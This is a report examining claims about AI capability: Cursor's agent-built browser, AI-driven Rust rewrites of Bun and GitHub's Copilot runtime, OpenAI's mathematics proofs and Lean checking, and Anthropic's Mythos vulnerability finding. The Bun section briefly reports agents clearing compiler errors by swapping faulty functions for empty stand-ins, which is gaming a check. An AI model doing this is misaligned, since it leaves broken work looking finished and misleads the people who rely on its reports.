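Cursor first let the agents coordinate as equals. According to ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026), this failed because the agents avoided risky tasks and held each other up with locks, which stop two programs from changing the same thing at once. Lin then gave them separate roles. Planners broke the browser into tasks, sometimes through sub-planners, and each worker carried out a task. At the end of every cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was finished.

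Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, adds details from an interview. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, roughly 300 to a machine, and made thousands of commits (saved changes) an hour. In a run that Lin demonstrated, nine planners had 111 CSS tasks under way and 232 finished. The planners divided the work so that agents rarely changed the same code at the same time. The agents could look up the web standards and compare screenshots of their pages with correct ones. Lin could stop a run once it had started but not steer it. The longest run lasted about a week.

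Lin reported over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put the total at more than three million lines in thousands of files. Willison later reported about 1.6 million lines of Rust, so the totals may cover different things. None of them measures whether the browser worked.

### What Cursor claimed

Lin worded his post carefully. He wrote that Cursor had given the agents the goal of "building a web browser from scratch" and showed a video of the result, but he never said that they had reached the goal. He concluded that hundreds of agents could make "real progress on ambitious projects".

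Truell made a bolder claim on X, writing "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor" in a post quoted in Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He described the rendering engine, which turns code into a visible page, as "from-scratch in Rust", and listed parts including layout, text shaping and "a custom JS VM", an engine for running JavaScript. But he added that the browser "kind of works".

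His post drew more than six million views, Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. The headline continued "to build and run a web browser for a week—with no human help", but the agents ran for a week, not the browser. The article called the browser buggy and incomplete, and quoted a Cursor engineer who would not give up Chrome for it. ZenML's summary credits the agents with "successfully building a web browser from scratch", which presents Lin's goal as a result.

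### What developers found in the code

Cursor had published the code, so the checking took two days. On 16 January the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the browser would not compile, meaning that the computer could not turn the code into a program that runs. The attempt stopped with 34 errors, and the developer could not find a commit among the latest 100 that compiled cleanly. Cursor had supplied neither build instructions nor a version known to work. The developer called the code "AI slop" and concluded that the browser had seemingly never compiled.

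Lin later told Willison that the errors were a deliberate trade-off. If every commit had to compile, agents would spend their time waiting for one another, so he let them introduce small errors that other agents fixed a few commits later. He said the number of errors stayed steady. His explanation weakens the inference that the browser never worked. At thousands of commits an hour, 100 commits may cover only a few minutes of work, and the project had nearly 30,000. But the trade-off is a poor excuse for the version Cursor released, because Cursor could have stopped the agents, fixed the remaining errors and labelled a working version before the announcement.

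Developers also found that the agents had not written everything from scratch. FastRender used the HarfBuzz library for text shaping and Taffy for two common kinds of page layout. It also contained QuickJS, a JavaScript engine, alongside the agents' own unfinished one. People had written all three, and each does a job on Truell's list. The components were listed in a public file, which Truell could have checked before writing "from-scratch". Lin said the agents had picked almost all of them themselves, because his instructions never specified which parts they had to write. One agent had added QuickJS as a stopgap while others worked on the real engine. Lin conceded that the agents should perhaps have written some of the borrowed parts, and said Cursor was removing Taffy in a new experiment.

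Some critics understated what the project had achieved. One Hacker News commenter dismissed it as a "non-functional wrapper" for Servo, an existing browser engine. FastRender did use an HTML parser from Servo, but a browser engine does most of its work after parsing.

### What Willison saw

By 19 January Cursor had fixed the build and added instructions. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared beside one of them. His own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark was repeated where it should have appeared once. He took these glitches as a sign that FastRender was not just a wrapper around an established engine, which would not have produced them.

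JavaScript did not work because an agent had switched it off while the engine was unfinished, so users could not yet benefit from the "custom JS VM". In the interview a few days later, Lin loaded Wikipedia and CNN, and Willison found both usable but a little slow. Lin also said that Cursor had never meant FastRender to be a usable product.

Willison tested a repaired version, and his test does not show whether agents or people made the final repairs. Still, he had predicted weeks earlier that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he now wrote that he might have been "off by three years". FastRender was much more than slop that had never run, though it was far from a full browser.

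The code was hard to maintain, however. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees. The firm also equated the code, over three million lines by its count, with about 110 years of one person's work. That figure only restates how much code there was, so it isn't evidence of an enormous achievement.

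### One person and one agent

The critic, embedding-shapes, then tried to do better, building a browser over three days in January with a single agent, OpenAI's Codex. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, tested it on 27 January. It had about 20,000 lines of Rust, one-eightieth of his figure for FastRender. It used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. It displayed Willison's blog with everything in the right place but one image missing.

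This browser fit the description "from scratch" better than Cursor's did. It also weakened the impression that a basic browser required millions of lines of code and thousands of agents. Willison had believed something similar but changed his mind.

The same result is strong evidence that AI agents could write a browser. The browser's maker was annoyed by Cursor's hype and had no reason to exaggerate what the agents could do, and people could download the browser and run it. Anyone who had concluded otherwise from the failed builds was proved wrong within two weeks.

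The small browser did not replicate Cursor's experiment, because a skilled engineer directed the agent throughout, whereas Cursor's agents ran without guidance. Cursor had first tried a single agent, but the task overwhelmed it, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of Cursor's follow-up post. Human direction may explain why one agent was enough for the small browser. Cursor's experiment therefore still showed something interesting about how long a large group of agents can keep working unsupervised, which was close to what Lin had originally written.

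### Bun moves to Rust in 11 days

Later claims about large AI-written programs came with better evidence. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. In May 2026 he had Claude agents translate all 535,496 lines, and on 8 July he published an account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026).

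Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for expressing Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried them on three files before attempting all 1,448. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust and two others checked the new code for mistakes without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of the code compiled at that point.

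The compiler found about 16,000 errors, and Sumner had the agents work through them as a list. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

The new code then had to pass Bun's own tests, which predated the rewrite. They were in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on both the old program and the new one. They made more than a million checks on each main operating system. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, 11 days after starting, once every test passed on all six versions of Bun. He also checked that the tests were really running, and reported that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

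Although the translation passed the tests, Sumner listed 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and now broke, and said the team had fixed them all. One involved a check that also did some necessary work in the Zig version. Rust leaves that check out of finished programs, so the work stopped happening in the version people used.

Outsiders could confirm much of this. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* reconstructs the agents' work stage by stage from the public commits. Sumner wrote that Anthropic's Claude Code had been using the new Bun since 17 June, three weeks before his post. Willison searched the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files. Another company, Prisma, had also launched a test version of a product on the new Bun after finding that it fixed memory leaks the company had run into with the old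 one.

Cursor's browser, FastRender, made at least one developer more suspicious of Bun. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) recalled FastRender and another AI coding project, urged caution about any claim that supports a company's large valuation, and then downloaded Bun's code. On 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge, Bun had only a preview release in Rust. Its automated account had 2,475 proposed changes open, up from 1,277 on 9 July. Lockwood also objected that Sumner's figure of $165,000 covered only AI usage before the merge and left out staff and testing machines. He guessed $10,000 a day, which put the total at close to $800,000. He acknowledged that the Bun team had never claimed to have finished the work for $165,000. His criticisms are good reasons to doubt that the rewrite cost so little, but they don't cast much doubt on whether agents translated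 the program.

### GitHub's rebuild

GitHub similarly used Copilot to migrate the software that runs its Copilot agents to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, described the result in September as 800,000 lines of production Rust. The work took about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that it required around $120,000 in AI usage and three weeks of Stephen Toub's own time. Toub estimated that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

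GitHub replaced the old software one piece at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way. Downie (2026) notes in *Making the migration affordable* that the work went in as 128 separate changes and that the existing tests ran against the new code throughout. A serious fault would have had many chances to show up before the project was finished.

GitHub's post on X credited "just one engineer and a team of agents", again leaving out a qualification from the engineer's own account. Toub had written that a single developer did the work "primarily". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that teammates built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the code, and that no human read all 800,000 lines. He calls the headline true in a narrow sense, and admits that he gave his own video a similar title. GitHub's speed figures for the new software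 come from its own benchmarks, so they are less certain than the fact that the software is in use.

Both rewrites were easier to check than Cursor's browser, partly because the old program already does the job, so anyone who has it can run the two versions side by side. Engineer's Codex observes that a new program offers no such comparison, and that even in a rewrite agents tend to miss behaviour nobody wrote down. Successful rewrites are therefore weaker evidence that agents can design something new. But browsers also have public test suites, which Willison had called the "cheat code" for building one with AI. Outsiders would have learned far more about FastRender from its score on those tests than from its line count.

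## OpenAI's mathematics claims, from retraction to proof

In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics. The claim was false, and he deleted it. In May 2026 the company announced that another model had disproved a famous conjecture, and that claim was true. Experts can determine whether a proof is correct without access to the model that wrote it, but they can't tell from the proof how much help the model had, and they may disagree about who deserves credit for its ideas.

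### Ten solutions that already existed

The ten problems came from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed thousands of questions before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists more than a thousand of them on his Erdős Problems website and marks each one open or solved. The site sometimes lists a problem as open after a solution has been published. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years earlier.

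On 12 October 2025 Sebastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had just "solved" problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". The post clearly did not claim new mathematics.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces what happened next. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Then Kevin Weil, the vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them "open for decades".

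Sellke correctly described the problems as "listed as open", since Bloom's website listed them that way, but Weil's claim that they were "previously unsolved" was false. The word "found" made the mistake easier to make, because it can mean either working out a solution or looking one up. The Decoder criticised Bubeck for also using the phrase "found solutions" although he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

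Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a solution. Nusca (2025) covered the story on Monday 20 October in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* By then, Weil's post was gone, OpenAI staff who had spread it had apologised, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had called the affair "embarrassing".

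GPT-5 had still found papers that the keeper of the list had missed, and Bloom described its literature search as "already useful and impressive enough". Some of the criticism then exaggerated the failure. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But Bubeck's first post had given the age of the solution, so the claim of originality came from Weil, not GPT-5. Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". The retraction showed that GPT-5 had not solved ten open problems, but it was very weak evidence about what the company's next models would do.

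People with no commercial interest made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first solution of an Erdős problem by AI alone. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. Barreto admitted that he had "fallen for this twice". Ten days later he and a friend, Liam Price, obtained a solution to a different problem, again from a public OpenAI model, and nobody could find an earlier solution. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open. It reported four new solutions separately from nine old ones that people had forgotten.

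### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. On a grid of whole-number points, 12 points lie exactly 5 units from any given point: four along the axes, such as (5, 0), and eight off them, such as (3, 4). If you shrink the grid until that distance is 1, most points have 12 partners, and the total number of pairs approaches 6*n*. Some larger distances give most points many more partners, and by choosing among them Erdős reached *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the count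 grows only slightly faster than *n*.

He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* was large enough. Most experts believed the conjecture for 80 years.

OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding, for some fixed number δ above zero, arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*. Its proof gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that 0.014 works. At that rate, a million times as many points would produce about 1.21 million times as many pairs. The gain is small, but the conjecture had ruled out any fixed δ above zero. The exact rate is still unknown, and the best proven upper limit is *n*^(4/3).

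The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that contain many more elements of length 1, and turned their elements into points on the plane. Sawin explains in the companion paper why people had missed this approach. Taking larger and larger sets of points from any one such system gives Erdős's old bound again. The model instead kept the size limit fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of more and more complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using increasingly complicated systems, but he found the idea "very scary".

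### How OpenAI announced it

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the proof, an abridged record of the model's reasoning and a link to a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians. In that paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the nine vouched for the result, gave a shorter proof of their own and added individually signed comments. The argument takes only a few pages for a reader with graduate training in number theory, so many other mathematicians could check it.

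One of the nine was Bloom, who wrote that the AI's original proof was "completely valid". Another was Daniel Litt, who works in a different area but knew some of the number theory involved. Sellke, whose October post came just before Weil's, was one of two people at OpenAI who asked Litt to check the proof. Litt soon convinced himself it was correct. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* dates the model's discovery to about two weeks before the announcement, so OpenAI had only that long to arrange all this.

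October's mistake was also much less likely with this problem. Noga Alon of Princeton thought it fair to say that every mathematician in the field had worked on it, so an old journal was very unlikely to contain a forgotten solution. Five weeks before the announcement, Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, which he wrote partly to answer people who had concluded from earlier AI successes that all Erdős problems were trivial.

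### How much the model did alone

OpenAI said that the model had solved the problem "autonomously". It described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, without special training for mathematics or added software to steer its search for a proof. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, accepted this account and said the problem was the first famous open problem that AI had solved "with no human intervention" after training, apart from someone giving it the problem.

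According to a footnote in the companion paper, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The document OpenAI published therefore differs from the model's original, though the footnote limits the changes to the presentation. Outsiders rely on OpenAI for this history. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, studied the model's reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, tried a wide range of ideas, and worked methodically once it had the crucial one. His findings fit OpenAI's account, but OpenAI also supplied the record of the reasoning he studied.

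A later experiment makes the claim easier to believe, because it suggests that a model could reach the proof's central idea without a mathematician supplying it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many cooperating agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach as OpenAI's proof. However, the team already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have influenced how they set up the run, and their system had the kind of scaffolding that OpenAI said its model did not use.

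Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard pointed out that the result "does not show us all the times AI has claimed to have a proof" and been wrong. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement did not say how many the model had failed to solve. That number doesn't affect whether this proof is correct, but it matters a great deal for estimating how good the model is.

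Wood also thought that a group of experts like the nine would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof. She added that nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a group. Bloom credited the model with patience and broad knowledge rather than a powerful new method. Tsimerman warned against calling a proof obvious after the fact.

### A model that the public had not seen

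OpenAI gave the model no name or release date in the announcement. Outsiders had seen little of the company's internal models before then. One glimpse came in early 2026 from First Proof, a set of ten research problems that had taken their authors weeks to months to solve. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had probably solved at least five, while public models such as ChatGPT and Gemini solved two. OpenAI had first claimed six. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* notes that experts found one of the model's confident proofs wrong, and that OpenAI's researchers had sometimes prompted the model as it worked.

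This sign that internal models were well ahead of public ones was easy to miss. In January, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, Litt put current models at "about the level of a contest problem", a view the publication calls obsolete by May. Bloom was surprised that most of the new Erdős results were coming from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, rather than from companies with stronger internal ones. Someone judging OpenAI by its public models would therefore have underestimated it until the day of the announcement.

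### Hundreds of proofs and what Lean checks

On 1 August OpenAI announced its next batch, ten results from an internal version of a model called Astra. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the company published formal, computer-checkable proofs of all ten. Willison (2026) called this "a decent level of transparency" but wanted to see the prompts. He also noted that OpenAI gave the cost of each success, under $2,000, without saying how often it had spent that much and failed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* records that an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, did acknowledge that the company had tried other major problems without success.

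On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is intractable. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, saw a completely new construction in the proof.

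Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions and from steps already proved. It can't check that the definitions and the final statement mean what people think they mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is true but weaker than the advertised theorem is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof that Lean accepts. A person has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, which may mean reading thousands of lines of definitions.

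According to Xena's figures, OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had said only that some code accompanied each of the roughly 290 papers, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" may well assume that Lean has checked the main result. By mid-November, three of the papers without code had been withdrawn over a sign error.

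Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked Xena's writer to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. His computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Guu (2026) adds in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* that a formal statement's meaning can change when somebody updates the libraries it depends on, so code can keep compiling while its users lose track of what it proves. Even when evidence can be checked this way, most people still trust experts to read the definitions.

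### What a correct proof can still overstate

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. It made the announcement on a press call, before anyone outside the company had seen the proof. The equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that their solutions can break down in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that the published version narrowed the claim. The method relies on a force acting on the fluid, which the problem's official wording permits. Scientific American therefore described the problem as solved "as written", but not in the form that many experts have in mind.

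Credit was also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been using Codex to work on the problem with a colleague, and said he did not know how OpenAI had reconstructed their approach so quickly. By his account, Bubeck denied that the model had access to his prompts but would not say whether its training had included user data. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) noted that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together.

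On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a mathematically well-defined object in four dimensions. Yang and Mills wrote down the first theory of this kind in 1954, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts, and physicists use such a theory to describe the strong nuclear force. The proof is correct, but it solves only half of another Clay problem, so it would be an overclaim to say that OpenAI had solved the Yang–Mills problem. The other half, the "mass gap", requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November.

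OpenAI gave the proof to five physicists and mathematicians: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They withheld it while they checked it, which annoyed mathematicians who wanted to read it. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that on 5 November the committee was still promising only the Lean version, and that the 1,147 written pages would have to wait. The Lean proof came out on 10 November, 15 days after OpenAI's announcement. Until then the public had to take OpenAI's word and wait for the committee, although a computer could have checked the logic.

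*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 25 November 2026) summarizes the committee's review of OpenAI's first submission. The committee wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them, which confirmed OpenAI's claim.

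The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. Wood had made a similar complaint in May about the unit distance proof, which used ideas from several earlier papers without citing them appropriately. She wrote that if a person left out such references, mathematicians would assume they had come up with the ideas independently. Mathematicians can't assume that about a model that has, in some sense, read everything. Missing credit makes a model look more original than it was, as also happened in October 2025. Lean would have accepted all ten of those old solutions if somebody had translated them, because it can't check who solved a problem first.

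Douglas and colleagues concluded that a short delay for checking is valuable but that they should not set such a policy themselves. They released everything else they had the same day, labeled as unassessed.

### Did the retraction delay belief?

Gowers's reaction to the result in May suggests that mathematicians had not stopped trusting OpenAI after October 2025. He first heard about it from Bubeck on a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, which he would have found much more alarming than the actual result. Rather than dismiss this as more hype, he spent the evening "adjusting my world view", and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had found a counterexample.

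Others who commented at the time also accepted the result. Alon called it "an outstanding achievement", and Tsimerman said he would have accepted the paper for any journal. Wood was more cautious about what it meant, but her caution came from mathematicians' experience of false AI proofs, not from Weil's post.

These nine people are not a fair sample of outsiders. They had the proof before the public did, and at least some of them read it because OpenAI had asked them to. Tsimerman announced in July that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI. But a wider group later reacted similarly. Yuen (2026) began *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* with "Wow", within a day of the August results, one of which concerned a problem he had worked on for about two years as a student. An essay on Schneier on Security that month argued that AI models are "nowhere near as capable as experienced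 academic mathematicians", but even it described their results as stunning. Its argument was about what the results meant for the profession, not whether they were correct.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cited the October backlash as a reason to scrutinise the May claim. A Quanta Magazine reporter who began looking into AI and mathematics in autumn 2025 had expected little, partly because he was used to hype from technology companies and partly because he had found language models unreliable. By early 2026 his reporting had changed his mind. General hype may have delayed that change by a few months, but he doesn't single out the Erdős episode.

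The retraction therefore seems to have done little to make mathematicians doubt OpenAI, mainly because they could read the proof. It may even have encouraged the company to arrange for outside checkers before its next big claim, although OpenAI has not said so. Bloom later helped build a better test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that he selected, all open as of August 2026. The statements are written in Lean, and every AI system gets the same fixed budget to prove or disprove them.

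## Claude Mythos Preview, a real advance called marketing

Mathematicians could check OpenAI's proofs because OpenAI published them. In April 2026 Anthropic made a claim it could not support the same way, because publishing its best evidence would have shown attackers how to break into computers.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

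Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different abilities, and much of the later argument came from treating them as one. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, while exploiting it means building the attack, which might crash a machine or take control of it. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but almost never exploited them by itself, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical post of the same day.

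### Why outsiders could not test it

Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block a model's most dangerous outputs. In the meantime, it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could use the model to repair important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

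Everyone else couldn't run the model, and they couldn't read about most of its findings because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They did describe a few fixed flaws, including one that had let attackers remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic found it in a search of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total.

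Sceptics had seen an AI company withhold a model before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, then released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. One reader of *Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that "GPT2 was 'too dangerous to release' as a marketing strategy too".

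OpenAI had warned about a general harm that was hard to measure, whereas Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of specific flaws, which the software's makers would eventually confirm or reject. Another reader of the essay argued that inventing the flaws would be a very strange marketing ploy, because people would find out so quickly.

Still, withholding a model is weak evidence that it is as capable as its developer claims. The essay suggested that Anthropic, which planned to sell shares to the public, might be building excitement about a model that was not ready for release. Anthropic also priced Mythos Preview at five times the price of Opus 4.6 once partners had used up their credits. If few customers would have paid that much, Anthropic gave up little revenue by holding the model back.

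### Thousands of flaws, 198 human reviews

The AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist. She noted that Anthropic had given neither a comparison with existing automated security tools nor a false-positive rate (how often a tool reports a flaw that isn't there). She also argued that withholding the model kept independent experts from checking the company's claims.

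The false-positive rate mattered because people had reviewed only a small share of the model's findings. Anthropic's contractors had examined 198 reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the remaining reports were as accurate, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

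But Anthropic had chosen the 198 reports it sent contractors for their severity, so they were not a random sample. Security researcher Bruce Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called what outsiders had seen a "highlight reel" and noted that they did not know how often Mythos had flagged sound code.

Anthropic had a partial answer. Most of the flaws it described were errors in how a program uses memory, and a standard tool can confirm many of these by catching the error while the program runs. Anthropic had earlier sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Most of the thousands of flaws were therefore probably real too. It was less certain how many were serious, because a real error can be almost harmless. Carlini and colleagues said that one of their own showcase examples, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, would be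 hard to turn into a working attack.

### What small models could find

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, wrote the day after the announcement that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played". In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he argued that Anthropic had tested Mythos with some defences switched off, that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could already do a fair amount of the same work.

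The evidence about open-weight models came from AISLE, a start-up with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, extracted the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models he tested detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of words), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one small model identified the whole problem, and another classified the code as secure.

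Fort had shown the models where to look, and sometimes hinted at what to look for. One reader in an online discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, compared this to finding a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack.

The models also had trouble recognising sound code. Chase Brower pointed out on X that one of them still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after the fix. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions and published the results on 9 April, two days after Anthropic's announcement. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the old code and in 12 of the 18 on the fixed code.

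These models were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to give a warning when the flaw was there as when it wasn't. If one piece of code in a thousand has a serious flaw, a warning raises the chance that a piece has one from 0.1% to 0.15%, so a person would have to check more than 600 false alarms for each real flaw. Ordinary code might cause fewer false alarms than code that closely resembles a known flaw, and one of the six models made no mistakes on either version. But a model that spots a flaw when someone points to it may be little use for searching a whole operating system.

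AISLE had a commercial interest in the outcome. It argues that results depend more on the system built around a model than on the model itself, and it makes such a system. The AISLE marketing page *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites Fort's tests in support. But Fort published the full transcripts, listed most of these weaknesses himself, and wrote that Mythos was almost certainly very capable. He complained that Anthropic had made the model's abilities sound too exclusive.

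Fort responded to the objection about preselected code with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. He wrote a simple scanner that gave each of the roughly 35,000 source files in FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, to one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of possible flaws remained after the scanner's own checks, and Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. He reported several to FreeBSD, whose maintainers confirmed some of them. All the experiments together cost under $100 in model use, not counting the time people spent on review.

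In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar recounts how an outsider repeated part of this work with two open-weight models. A model found the known FreeBSD flaw but reported it among many false alarms. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later counted the publicly recorded flaws from one FreeBSD release cycle and found three credited to Anthropic and three to AISLE.

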